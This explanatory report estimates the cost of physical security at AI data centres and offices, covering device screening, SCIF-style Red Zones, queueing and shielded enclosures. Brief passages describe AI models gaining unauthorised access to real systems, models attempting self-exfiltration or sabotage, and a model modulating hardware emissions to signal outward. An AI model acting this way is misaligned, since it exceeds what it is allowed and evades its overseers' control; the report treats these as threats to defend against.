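# The cost of physical security at AI facilities: device screening, maintenance and exclusion zones

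## What the security protects and how its cost is counted

Physical security at an AI facility keeps unauthorised people, devices, vehicles and aircraft away from the machines inside, and stops the machines' signals from getting out. Two kinds of place need it: data centres, where thousands of specialised chips train and run AI models, and offices, often in another city, where staff design those models and send jobs to the chips. Ordinary data centres already have fences, cameras and guards. The protections that security specialists now discuss for advanced AI go much further, and most come from other kinds of facility, such as intelligence vaults and weapons sites. Few AI developers publish what they spend on physical security, so an estimate of the cost has to start with what the facility holds, who would want to attack it, and what the same facility would cost with no special protection.

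### Assets and threats

Model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, are the most valuable thing on the premises because whoever copies them has the model. For this reason, the US research organisation RAND (2024) focused its report *Securing AI Model Weights* on them. The report cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who gets the weights avoids the training cost and, by RAND's estimate, pays less than half a cent to run about 750 words through the model. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so copying them over a network takes time and monitoring tends to detect it, but a pocket-sized drive can also hold a few terabytes.

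Research secrets about a model are harder to protect than its weights. The model's architecture, the structure that engineers fix before training begins, contains far less information than the weights, and many more people need to know it. As RAND points out, an engineer can leave with it memorized, and no search at the door will find it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most heavily protected AI sites, adds two less obvious assets. These are the data going into a model, which an attacker could poison, and the text coming out, which a rival could use to train an imitation.

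Security also protects the chips, which with their networking account for about two-thirds of the cost of building an AI data centre, and the uninterrupted running of the whole plant, on which customers and the developer's own research depend. A saboteur can do damage without copying anything, by cutting the power, wrecking the cooling or subtly changing the training code. RAND's report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and treats sabotage as important but out of scope. The difference between theft and sabotage matters for cost because the protections do not substitute for one another. A metal-lined wall that stops radio signals does little against a truck bomb, for example, and a wide empty field around the building is little help against an employee smuggling out a drive.

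The AI system itself may also be an attacker. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a distinct form of insider threat. There is now some evidence that models will use access nobody meant them to have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' safeguards for testing, and the models reached the internet through a misconfiguration in another firm's test environment. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave one of the models internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. The weak point in the first three cases was a connection that should not have existed, and removing connections is partly a physical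 job. None of the four cases involved a break-out from a hardened data centre.

Thiergart and colleagues include no measures specific to a model escaping in their first draft because, they argue, defences against hostile states overlap substantially with defences against escape. The overlap seems partial, since a model would need a cable or a cooperative person to escape, and guards and door searches stop people but not data sent over a cable.

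### How strong the protection must be

RAND sorts AI security into five levels according to the attacker that a facility can probably withstand. Level 1 stops amateurs, Level 2 stops professionals making opportunistic, low-effort attempts, and Level 3 stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Level 4 covers the ordinary operations of the most capable state cyber agencies, and Level 5 covers their top-priority operations. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts, who sometimes disagreed sharply, and describes its attacker classes as thresholds along a continuum. The levels are best read as a shared vocabulary rather than as measurements.

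Security Level 5, or SL5, requires the most construction of any level and has its own draft standard. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, published version 0.1 in March 2026 after workshops with engineers from AI developers, data-centre operators and government security specialists. SL5 is meant to withstand an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts whose skills are years ahead of anything public. They can spend years and up to $1 billion on an attack, using infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to fully automating AI research, whose models would be worth more to a rival state than any product built on them.

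The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore covers only items with long lead times, such as buildings, hardware and vetted staff. A developer that builds to the standard pays for the construction even if it never activates SL5.

US government guidance does not yet cover the same topics. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls and the personnel to a separate initiative.

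Actual protection appears to be well below SL5. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but doubted that data centres could resist the strongest attackers. RAND had earlier counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the best of their time. Meta's model leaked in 2023, and a leak of a model from the French company Mistral came to light in January 2024. In both cases the developer had already shared the model with outsiders, one of whom passed it on. The leaks are therefore consistent with the report's finding of no confirmed theft, and stronger physical security at the data centres would not have prevented them.

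In the newest evidence, from December 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, a Reuters account published by Daily Sabah, describes a *Financial Times* report that puts both companies at or just below Level 3. The report relies on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, gives a harsher version that puts both below Level 3. Either way, they are about two levels short of SL5. The Reuters account describes models that are vulnerable to theft but reports no completed theft. This is mildly reassuring at best, because a capable intelligence service that had copied a set of weights would have strong reason to keep it secret.

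### Secure rooms, stray signals and air gaps

Much of the SL5 draft is based on an older kind of secure space, the SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility). A SCIF is a room or building that the US government has accredited for its most closely held intelligence. ICD 705, an intelligence directive, and its technical standards set the rules for building and running a SCIF.

The walls, floor and ceiling of a secure enclosure form one continuous barrier, with enough soundproofing that nobody outside can follow a conversation. The enclosure has no windows unless a safety code requires them. Every duct, pipe and cable that crosses the barrier needs treatment because it creates a gap. Sensors watch the entry points and the space within, and responders must answer an alarm within 5 minutes where secret material lies in the open, or within 15 minutes where staff have locked it in approved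 containers. A hall full of running servers looks more like the first case, so in practice it needs guards on the site or very near it.

Thiergart and colleagues adapt these rules for private companies. They call any area where protected information may be processed or stored a Red Zone, and they require builders to follow an applicable subset of ICD 705. The company's chief security officer or a site security manager accredits the Red Zone instead of the government, and a private vetting scheme replaces state clearances. A Red Zone is therefore built like a SCIF but is not legally one, and the price of a SCIF is only a guide to the price of a Red Zone. How closely the two prices match is unsettled, because the required subset depends on whether a developer fears only the theft of weights and cryptographic keys or also sabotage, escaping models and stolen research.

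TEMPEST is the US government's name for protection against eavesdropping on signals that equipment gives off unintentionally. Electronics emit faint radio waves and cause small fluctuations on the power line, and both can carry traces of what the machine is doing. A listener with a good receiver may be able to recover some of this information without entering the building. The countermeasures in the draft are radio-frequency shielding around the Red Zone, dedicated equipment to smooth the power supply, and a ban on wireless devices, so everything inside is connected by cable.

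An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside. The draft's version is slightly looser. The protected network connects to no external network, but its sites may be far apart and may communicate over links that pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether such long-distance links can withstand a state attacker.

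Inside that network they place a smaller area, the Weight Enclave, for machines with direct access to protected models. Each enclave must be in a single building and have a physical limit on how fast data can leave. At an illustrative limit of one megabit per second, transferring one terabyte out would take about 93 days, so even an intruder who got in would have to go unnoticed for months.

Construction budgets don't record how isolation limits a developer's business. RAND assumes that commercial models must be available online at nearly all times, and a model behind an air gap cannot serve the public. The network in the SL5 draft therefore supports development, training and internal use. A developer that also sells access to its models must either run them on other, less isolated machines or keep its best models off the market.

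### Adding up the cost

Security bills arrive in different forms. A company pays for a wall once and for guards every month, while an engineer who waits at a checkpoint never appears on an invoice. To compare them, all have to become yearly amounts:

yearly cost = annualised building premium + upkeep and guards + staff time + lost or delayed computing

The building premium is the extra cost of a secure building over an ordinary one that does the same work, so it excludes a fence that any data centre would have. Upkeep covers inspections, repairs and replacement parts. Staff time covers queues, escorts and slower work. If each of 500 employees loses one minute a day, the total over 250 working days is about 2,080 hours, roughly one full-time job. The last term covers chips that stand idle or start late because of a security rule.

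Annualising turns a one-off price into equal yearly payments over the life of the thing bought, including a return on the money tied up in it. The multiplier, which accountants call the capital recovery factor, is

r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the yearly cost of capital and n is the life in years. Suppose a set of interlocking security doors costs $1 million, lasts 15 years, and the company's capital costs 10 per cent a year. Then 1.10 to the power of −15 is 0.239, one minus that is 0.761, and 0.10 divided by 0.761 is 0.131. The doors cost about $131,000 a year. In the first year $100,000 of that is the return on capital and the remaining $31,000 pays down the price.

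The result is sensitive to n. If the same $1 million bought equipment that wears out in five years, the factor would be 0.264 and the yearly cost about $264,000. A shielded enclosure that must be replaced whenever the servers change therefore costs about twice as much per year as one that lasts as long as the building, even if the purchase price is the same.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, uses a factor of 0.13 for data-centre buildings and 0.24 for servers and networking. The factor for the doors in the example is almost exactly 0.13. Building work therefore costs about 13 per cent of its price each year, unless there is reason to expect a shorter or longer life.

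### The example site

All later calculations use the same hypothetical site, which has a data hall and a secure office. The hall measures 200 by 200 metres, giving it an area of 40,000 square metres (about 430,000 square feet) and a perimeter of 800 metres, and it supplies 100 megawatts (MW) to its computing equipment. The office has 100,000 square feet for 500 staff, or 200 square feet per person. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* also uses a hypothetical 100 MW data centre, to compare costs in two countries, and describes its results as provisional because public data are sparse.

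The ordinary costs come from two Epoch AI publications. *Methodology*, which documents Epoch AI's database of AI data centres, puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt (1,000 MW) of computing power, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. *The finances of AI* puts running costs at $0.9 billion a year for a typical one-gigawatt site. The figures for the example hall are one-tenth of these.

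| Item | Up-front cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $2.6 billion | $624 million (factor 0.24) |
| Building, land and utility works | $1.2 billion | $156 million (factor 0.13) |
| Power, maintenance, labour, tax and water | none | $90 million |
| Total | $3.8 billion | $870 million |

Epoch AI's own yearly total of $8.5 million per MW comes to $850 million for the hall. The small difference comes from rounding and land, which Epoch AI treats separately because it does not wear out. This report uses the lower figure as its baseline from here on.

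This estimate is rough, partly because Epoch AI modelled a one-gigawatt site and notes that costs do not scale linearly from 100 MW. An earlier version of the model, at 100 MW and with older servers, gave $10.8 million per MW, or $1.08 billion a year for the hall. The assumed life of the servers has an even larger effect. For the one-gigawatt site, a three-year life raises the yearly cost to about $13 billion and a seven-year life lowers it to $7 billion. The estimate also depends on whether the 100 MW covers only the servers. If it also had to cover cooling and other overheads, the hall would hold fewer servers and cost about $3 billion to build. As specified, the hall would draw roughly 127 MW in total, a little less than the 147 MW that Epoch AI estimates for one building of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas.

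Epoch AI's breakdown doesn't include offices. This has little effect on the total, which counts only the extra cost of making the office secure, and that depends on the price of secure rooms relative to ordinary ones.

At $850 million a year, the hall costs about $97,000 an hour. With Epoch AI's assumptions on price and usage, electricity accounts for roughly $59 million a year, or under $7,000 an hour, so an hour with the whole hall idle wastes about $90,000 even after the saving on power. Opening late causes a separate loss, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts at more than $500 million over the life of a 100 MW US data centre for a one-year delay.

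If security added 10 per cent to the $1.2 billion for building, land and utility works, the extra $120 million would cost about $16 million a year. A security rule that kept 2 per cent of the chips idle would cost about the same.

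## Screening people for phones and other devices

The 500 people in the example office carry phones, watches and earbuds, and some wear hearing aids or insulin pumps. Any of these may contain a microphone, a camera, memory or a radio. Shielding in the walls weakens a phone's signal, but the phone can still record all day and transmit after its owner leaves. A secure office therefore has to keep such devices out or control them closely, mostly at the door.

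### From the locker to the desk and back

Workers at an office built to the SL5 draft and run like a SCIF would leave their phones, watches and earbuds in lockers outside the secure perimeter. Lockers are cheap and deal with people who would otherwise carry a phone in out of habit, but they don't stop someone who locks up one phone and hides a second.

The next step is the identity check. For SCIFs, the rules are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), the technical standards for ICD 705. An automated entry system must use two of three proofs: a badge, a PIN of at least four random digits, and a biometric such as a fingerprint or iris scan. The chance of admitting an unauthorised person must be no more than one in 10,000, and the chance of refusing an authorised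 one no more than one in 1,000. If 500 staff each enter twice a day for 230 days, they make 230,000 entries a year. At the permitted limit, that means up to 230 wrongful refusals, or one every working day, and someone must be available to resolve each one. The check is good at stopping strangers and people with stolen badges, but an authorised employee who intends to steal will pass it.

The worker then steps into a vestibule, a small space between two interlocked doors, only one of which can open at a time. Thiergart and colleagues require a vestibule at every entry to and exit from a Red Zone, with sensors to confirm that only one person is inside. This stops tailgating, in which an intruder follows an employee through an open door, and makes it harder for two people to share a badge. It also slows entry, because everyone has to wait for the doors to cycle.

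Heavy secure doors are a further expense. *Federal Real Property*, a 2024 audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, covered visits to nine facilities with SCIFs. All nine had doors that took more force to open than the federal accessibility limit of five pounds. Seven lacked automatic openers on some doors, and an eighth had an opener that did not work. A vestibule doubles the number of doors, so it makes sense for a developer to buy powered ones from the start.

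A radio detector picks up the signals that phones, watches and earbuds send out. Bastille, which sells such a system, says it can locate devices and distinguish approved ones from the rest. Radio detectors miss flash drives and switched-off phones because neither sends a signal. A metal detector can find a phone whether or not it is on. But a memory card the size of a fingernail contains very little metal, and a detector sensitive enough to find one will also react to belt buckles and surgical implants. A search by hand can find what both detectors miss, but it is slow and staff dislike it.

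A detector is also useless if nobody acts on the alarm. Government Executive (2026) reported on covert GAO tests at 30 medical sites of the Department of Veterans Affairs, where staff at every site missed a multi-tool with a prohibited blade. Only two of the buildings had metal detectors. One was not in use, and officers ignored the other's alarm. Hospitals admit the public all day, so these results are a poor guide to how often guards at a secure office would fail. The ignored alarm is more relevant because the detector worked.

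False alarms make that kind of failure more likely. If a detector wrongly alarmed on 1 per cent of the 230,000 exits a year at the example office, guards would face 2,300 false alarms, or ten a day. If one employee a year tried to smuggle something out, more than 99.9 per cent of alarms would still be false, and guards would have little reason to take the next one seriously. The 1 per cent is an assumption, but the rate would have to be far lower for most alarms to be real.

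On the way out, the worker goes through the vestibule again and, at a strict site, through the same detector or search. Screening on entry keeps recording devices out, while screening on exit looks for things that were already inside, such as documents and spare drives. At an SL5 site, some drives will leave the building legitimately, because the draft requires transfers that exceed the Weight Enclave's data limit to travel on encrypted physical drives. The guard needs a way to tell these from stolen drives, such as a serial number and a signed release.

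Many sites save time by searching only some people. A 2023 U.S. Navy order requires commanders who manage SCIFs to carry out random checks at the entrance. If guards search a random tenth of those leaving, someone who takes out one document a day for ten days has a 65 per cent chance of being searched at least once (1 − 0.9^10). Someone who leaves once with a whole model on one drive has a 10 per cent chance. Random searches are therefore a weak defence against the theft of weights, though a reasonable one against slow leaks of paper.

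### Rules for phones, watches and drives

The SCIF specification sorts portable devices by what they can do. Low-risk devices, such as calculators and receive-only radios, neither record nor transmit, and the official who accredits the SCIF can let them in without further measures. Medium-risk devices can record or transmit, but a technician can physically disable those functions. Smartphones, cameras, recorders and anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth are high-risk. Inside the United States, a medium- or high-risk device may enter only after measures reduce its risk to low. The official can approve a high-risk device only if it belongs to the government or a contractor and serves official business.

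The specification's examples are dated and include pagers and personal digital assistants but not smartwatches or earbuds. Smartwatches and earbuds normally use Bluetooth, which puts them in the high-risk group with phones, but mechanical watches raise no issue.

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center lists flash drives and memory cards among its restricted technologies because they can carry data away, even though they have no microphone or radio. They may be a bigger danger to an AI developer than phones, because someone who connects a drive to the right machine can copy the model itself rather than just record a conversation about it. Besides searching people at the door, developers can disable the ports on their machines, which removes much of the reason to bring a drive in.

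A site that makes exceptions for medium- or high-risk devices needs a formal approval process, yearly refresher training for users, and a document for each device that lists its permitted use and remaining risk. Each user also signs an agreement that the government may seize the device for forensic examination and owes nothing for any damage. A private company would need its employees' consent to have the same power over their property. Electronic detection equipment is optional under the specification.

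The Department of Defense has additional rules. Its *Collaboration Peripherals in Secure Spaces* (2021) covers secure spaces in contractors' buildings as well as the department's own, and confirms that a 2018 memorandum restricting mobile devices in the Pentagon was still in force. An inspection checklist reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Information Assurance* (2025) treats a portable device in a classified area as a medium-severity fault unless a TEMPEST specialist has reviewed it and an authorising official has approved it.

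Detection became a higher priority after Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified military documents online. According to PBS's *Pentagon plans to protect classified information with tighter controls after documents leak*, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered closer monitoring of SCIFs in June 2023, including "appropriate electronic device detection systems and mitigation measures". Military Embedded Systems (2024) reports that the order directed facilities to "program for" such systems by 30 September 2024, which in Pentagon usage means to include them in spending plans. Bastille describes the same order as a mandate to install them by that date. Bastille sells the equipment, so the weaker reading seems safer.

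A phone detector probably would not have stopped Teixeira. According to the authorities, he began by typing out classified documents and later removed classified material, and paper emits no radio signal for a detector to pick up.

A January 2025 government memorandum requires every SCIF in the country, including older ones, to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028 (Security Industry Association, 2026). AI developers hoping to reach SL5 at about the same time may have to compete for the same installers and equipment.

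### Medical devices

A device ban cannot sensibly cover pacemakers. ATARC's *The Future of Secure Work* (2024), a working-group paper on medical devices in secure spaces, notes that a US regulator's database lists more than 6,000 types of electronic medical device. They range from simple hearing aids to systems that measure blood sugar and adjust an insulin pump. Many now use Bluetooth, and some have microphones.

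US intelligence agencies used to handle requests to bring in electronic medical devices case by case. At seven of the ten agencies that GAO reviewed, officials described problems in getting one agency's approval accepted at another, and one official called the process manual and laborious. In April 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued a directive, *Electronic Medical Devices*, that set common rules for SCIFs across the US government. Agencies must make every reasonable effort to allow the devices, but users need approval before bringing one in for the first time and again if its capabilities change. At least two officials review each request, including one from security and one who understands accessibility. They must reply within 30 days, and an approval normally lasts at least a year. A user who is refused gets written reasons and can appeal once, with an answer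 due within 15 days.

Fitness trackers do not count as medical devices under the directive, but an agency can approve one as an accommodation or on a medical provider's written advice. GAO accepted that the directive met its recommendation for consistent procedures. The directive was still on ODNI's official list in July 2026. The rules could change, because the intelligence community's policies are under review, according to a notice in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Memorandums*.

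The hardest cases are medical devices that depend on a phone. ATARC quotes a rule from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees US nuclear weapons work, that does not restrict medical devices but requires any phone paired with one to stay outside. A person whose glucose sensor sends readings only to a phone would need a separate receiver, which the employer might have to test and buy. ATARC also suggests keeping a list of devices that have already passed testing, switching off microphones and cameras, and monitoring for radio signals that do not match an approved device.

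The directive does not bind a private Red Zone, but the Americans with Disabilities Act requires private employers to make reasonable accommodations, so an AI developer would need a similar process. Administering it need not cost much. If 25 of the 500 staff need a yearly approval and each approval takes eight hours of staff time in total, the process takes 200 hours a year, or $30,000 at $150 an hour. Delay costs more per person. Someone who cannot enter the office for 30 days and has no useful work to do elsewhere loses about 21 working days, worth roughly $25,000, so it makes sense to start the review when a person accepts a job offer rather than on their first day.

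### What the time costs

Suppose each employee passes through the checkpoint four times a day (in, out for lunch, back in, and home) and each pass takes three minutes, including the locker and any queue. That is 12 minutes a day, or 46 hours per person over 230 working days. For 500 employees, the total is 23,000 hours a year. If an hour costs the employer $150, the yearly cost is $3.45 million.

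This is 2.5 per cent of an eight-hour day, equivalent to the full-time work of 12 or 13 people. It is about 0.4 per cent of the $850 million yearly cost of the example data hall. None of the inputs was measured at an AI company, so changing them one at a time is useful.

| Change to the base case | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| None | $3.45 million |
| 1 minute per passage | $1.15 million |
| 5 minutes per passage | $5.75 million |
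| 2 passages a day | $1.73 million |
| 6 passages a day | $5.18 million |
| 220 working days | $3.30 million |
| 250 working days | $3.75 million |
| $100 an hour | $2.30 million |
| $300 an hour | $6.90 million |

The number of working days hardly affects the cost. The other inputs have a larger effect, and because they are multiplied together, the cost ranges from about $370,000 with all the low values to almost $19 million with all the high values.

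Management controls some of these inputs. A canteen inside the secure area could remove two passages a day for everyone who uses it, saving up to $1.73 million a year. The phone ban itself adds passages, because people who would have glanced at a phone at their desk now walk out to the lockers to do it. One extra round trip a day adds two passages and the same $1.73 million a year.

### Queues and the number of lanes

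The three minutes depend on how busy the entrance is. Suppose five people arrive each minute in the morning and the office has three lanes, each with its own vestibule and detector. If each lane can clear two people a minute, the three together can clear six, so they are in use 5/6, or 83 per cent, of the time. Queues form despite the spare capacity because people arrive at uneven intervals. A lane's idle time at 8:50 does not shorten the queue when a group gets off a train at 8:55.

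A standard queueing formula gives the average wait in a single line that feeds all the lanes:

average wait = P / (c × m − a)

Here a is the number of arrivals per minute, c is the number of lanes, m is the number of people each lane clears per minute, and P is the probability that a new arrival finds every lane busy. The formula assumes that arrivals are random and that the time each person spends in a lane varies widely. With five arrivals a minute, P is 0.70 and the denominator is 6 − 5 = 1, so the average wait is 0.70 minutes, or 42 seconds. With the 30 seconds in the lane, that leaves a little under two minutes of the assumed three for the locker and the walk.

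| Arrivals per minute | Use of the three lanes | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 13 seconds |
| 5 | 83% | 42 seconds |
| 5.5 | 92% | 1 minute 42 seconds |
| 5.9 | 98% | 9 minutes 41 seconds |

Most of the increase comes from the denominator, the spare capacity. At five arrivals a minute, the lanes can shorten a queue by one person a minute. At 5.9, they can shorten it by only one person every ten minutes, so the queue from a small cluster of arrivals lasts a long time. If every passage took exactly 30 seconds, the waits would be roughly half as long but would rise in the same way.

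The waits in the table also assume that people keep arriving indefinitely, whereas a real morning rush ends. At five a minute, 500 people take 100 minutes to arrive. If they all came within an hour, 8.3 would arrive each minute, but three lanes can screen only six. By the end of the hour about 140 people would be in line, and the last of them would wait 23 minutes. Five lanes would bring use back down to 83 per cent of capacity. Staggering start times to spread arrivals over 100 minutes would achieve the same rate with three lanes, without any construction.

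The case for a fourth lane is less clear. At five arrivals a minute, it would cut the average wait from 42 seconds to about six, saving 500 people a total of about 1,140 hours over 230 mornings, worth $171,000. If the lane cost $131,000 a year, like the interlocking doors in the earlier example, it would just about pay for itself, provided that it needed no extra guard. It would also act as a spare. When one of three lanes is out of order, the other two clear only four people a minute, so the queue grows by one person a minute until the rush ends.

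### When the employer must pay for the wait

The $3.45 million counts lost time regardless of who bears the loss. The employer bears it for salaried researchers, who do less work for the same pay, while the law determines who bears it for hourly staff.

In *Integrity Staffing Solutions v. Busk* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that warehouse workers had no federal right to pay for time spent in anti-theft screening after their shifts, because the screening was not an integral part of the work they were hired to do. California's test is instead whether the worker is under the employer's control. In *Frlekin v. Apple* (2020), the state's Supreme Court ruled that Apple had to pay shop workers for time spent waiting for and undergoing compulsory exit searches of their bags and personal devices. Apple had argued that workers could avoid the search by not bringing a bag or a phone. The court found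 this unrealistic and stressed that the searches mainly served Apple's interests. Apple later settled the case for about $30 million. In *Huerta v. CSI Electrical Contractors* (2024), the same court applied similar reasoning to workers waiting in their cars for a compulsory inspection at a site's exit gate.

Both California rulings concern searches of workers as they leave. Compulsory screening on arrival raises the same issue of control, so a cautious employer in the state would pay for the time spent on both. The cost is modest. If 50 of the 500 staff are technicians paid $60 an hour, paying each of them for 46 hours of screening a year costs $138,000. If all 12 minutes a day fall outside an eight-hour shift, California's overtime rate of one and a half times regular pay raises this to $207,000. The Apple settlement suggests that employers who don't pay for this time face a larger risk,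 because they may later owe several years of back pay.

### What AI developers have disclosed

There is little public information about the leading developers' offices. In 2025, the *Financial Times* reported new security measures at OpenAI, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. The company introduced biometric access controls, tightened entry to its data centres, and kept internal systems offline unless an internet connection was explicitly approved. It also divided its research into compartments, which is known as "tenting". During development of the o1 model, code-named Strawberry, staff with access to the project could discuss it only with others who had access. OpenAI said the changes were part of a wider investment in security, not a response to any particular incident.

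Dividing information into compartments reduces how much any one employee could memorize and take out. But researchers also lose the chance to learn from a colleague who has already solved the same problem, and time sheets don't record that loss. The Decoder's summary mentions no phone lockers or searches, so OpenAI's reported measures seem much less strict than SCIF practice.

An October version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to sweeping its offices for hidden surveillance devices, according to a CNBC story carried by NBC Miami. A sweep can find a microphone that a visitor left under a table, which a door search may have missed. But sweeps are periodic, so if they took place once a month, a hidden recorder could work for up to a month before anyone found it. Neither account gives a cost.

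### Locked-down laptops and secure reading rooms

A developer could avoid some of this expense by protecting the information differently. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, from Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, propose two methods, mainly for outside auditors. Auditors who can only send queries to a model cannot test it thoroughly, because some tests require access to its internal workings, but handing them the weights risks a leak. The first method is a secure reading room, built like a SCIF, where auditors give up their phones at the door and then have full access to the model. The second is a laptop with no usable ports and a minimal operating system, used only to connect to the developer's own computers. The developer can watch for unusual activity and lock the laptop remotely.

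The laptop protects weights well. Suppose a thief photographs its screen once a second and each image captures 5,000 characters, or about five kilobytes. Copying one terabyte would take 200 million photographs and more than six years of nonstop work. A thief who could make the screen display dense machine-readable patterns would go much faster, so the developer has to restrict what the laptop can show. The laptop offers almost no protection for research secrets, since a description of a model's architecture fits in a few photographs. A reading room or device-free office also prevents such photographs.

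Volkov and colleagues believe that reading rooms could easily be cost-effective in AI hubs and universities, but leave the cost analysis to later work. They also leave open how much the inconvenience would reduce an auditor's productivity, suggesting it could be 20 per cent, a factor of two or a factor of ten. This range matters more than the price of the room. At $150 an hour and 1,840 hours a year, a team of ten auditors costs $2.76 million. If they become 20 per cent less productive, the same work costs an extra $690,000 a year. The extra cost is $2.76 million if their productivity halves, and almost $25 million if it falls to a tenth.

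At the same rate, the example office's 500 staff cost $138 million a year. Time spent at the door accounts for 2.5 per cent of that, while a 20 per cent loss of productivity would cost $27.6 million, eight times as much. The most important unknown in the cost of a secure office is therefore whether working without phones and the internet slows AI researchers by 2 per cent or by 20. A developer could measure this by moving one team into such an office for a few months.

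If only 100 of the 500 staff needed the device-free office and the others used locked-down laptops elsewhere, the cost of screening time would fall to $690,000. This arrangement could suit a developer mainly worried about criminals or ordinary insiders stealing weights. It would not meet the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which requires every point of access to the protected network, including laptops, to be inside a Red Zone.

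## Building shielded rooms and racks

Equipment that belongs in a Red Zone can leak data even when phones are banned. Every server, screen and cable carries changing electric currents, which create electric and magnetic fields that spread into the surrounding space, so the wire acts as a small antenna. If the current depends on the data that the machine is handling, so does the field, which is why TEMPEST protection exists. Signals also travel out along any metal that crosses the wall, such as a power cable or a water pipe.

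Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an advanced AI model could deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out. They cite no case of this, and a model that tried it would need an accomplice with a receiver nearby.

### How metal weakens a signal

When an electromagnetic field reaches a sheet of metal, it drives currents that produce an opposing field. The surface reflects part of the energy, and the metal turns part of the rest into heat. The shielding works only if the currents can flow freely over the whole surface. At a gap, they must flow around it, and the gap then radiates on the far side much like an antenna. A shielded enclosure therefore needs metal on all six sides, with good electrical contact at every joint.

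Engineers express the result in decibels:

shielding effectiveness = 20 × log10(field without shield / field with shield)

Each 20 dB of shielding reduces the field by a factor of ten, so 40 dB reduces it by a factor of 100 and 100 dB by a factor of 100,000. Power is proportional to the square of the field, so a 100 dB enclosure lets out one ten-billionth of the power.

Low frequencies are the hardest to block. A copper sheet 1 mm thick absorbs more than 130 dB of a signal at 1 MHz (a million cycles a second) but only about 4 dB at 1 kHz (a thousand cycles a second). Reflection makes up for the weak absorption of electric fields but does much less against magnetic fields. Steel absorbs low frequencies better than copper because it is magnetic, but low-frequency magnetic fields still get through. ETS-Lindgren's *Shielding Model Series 81 Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosure* (2026), a manufacturer's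 datasheet, lists 100 dB of shielding against magnetic fields at 100 kHz, 56 dB at 14 kHz and only 20 dB at 1 kHz.

An enclosure shields only as well as its weakest part. If the walls attenuate signals by 100 dB and the door by 60 dB, a receiver near the door will measure slightly under 60 dB of attenuation, and thicker walls would not help. For this reason, the US National Security Agency's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), known in the trade as NSA 94-106, rates an enclosure by its lowest test result.

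### Walls, seams and doors

Much of the public detail on construction comes from *RFI/EMI Shielding* (2007), a US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) guide specification for military buildings. It describes two kinds of wall, welded and bolted. Welded walls are made of steel sheets a few millimetres thick that overlap by at least 50 mm, with a continuous weld sealing every seam. Bolted walls use factory-made panels, usually plywood with thin steel on one or both faces, clamped together by metal strips.

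USACE recommends welding where a building needs 100 dB over a long life. It associates bolted panels with about 50 dB of maintained protection, a life of ten years or less, and more upkeep. Makers claim higher attenuation for bolted rooms. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, an article in the engineering trade magazine In Compliance, describes modular systems that reach 100 dB at 10 GHz. Both figures could be right, because a new panel room can pass its first test and then lose performance as its joints loosen. The NSA requires an enclosure to keep its rated attenuation for at least five years without anyone retightening the bolts.

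At a 10 per cent cost of capital, a bolted-panel enclosure that lasts ten years costs 16.3 per cent of its price each year, and a welded steel one that lasts 30 years costs 10.6 per cent. Bolted panels would therefore have to be about 35 per cent cheaper than welded steel to break even, before counting their additional upkeep. They make more sense in a leased office that the developer may leave within ten years, because the developer can take the panels with it.

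A larger shield has more places where faults can occur. If the example hall is 10 metres high, its floor, roof and walls cover 88,000 square metres. Steel sheets measuring 1.2 by 2.4 metres would need about 110 kilometres of welded seam. The NSA requires at least one measurement for every 180 square feet of surface, so the hall would need measurements at more than 5,000 places before it could open. USACE advises placing the shield of a large building at least a metre inside the outer walls so that people can reach it for tests and repairs. In the example hall, a one-metre gap would take up about 800 square metres, or 2 per cent of the floor.

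The floor is difficult to build correctly and even more difficult to repair. Builders lay its steel before most of the other work and often cover it with 100 mm of concrete. The US Air Force opposes covering the steel because that makes it hard to test or repair, and requires its projects to get a waiver first.

Doors are difficult because they interrupt a shield that has to be continuous. In a common design, a metal blade around the door's edge presses into rows of springy metal fingers in the frame. USACE wants a new door to perform 10 or 20 dB better than the enclosure as a whole, because the contacts wear with use. If both doors of an entrance vestibule are shielded, the enclosure stays closed while people pass through.

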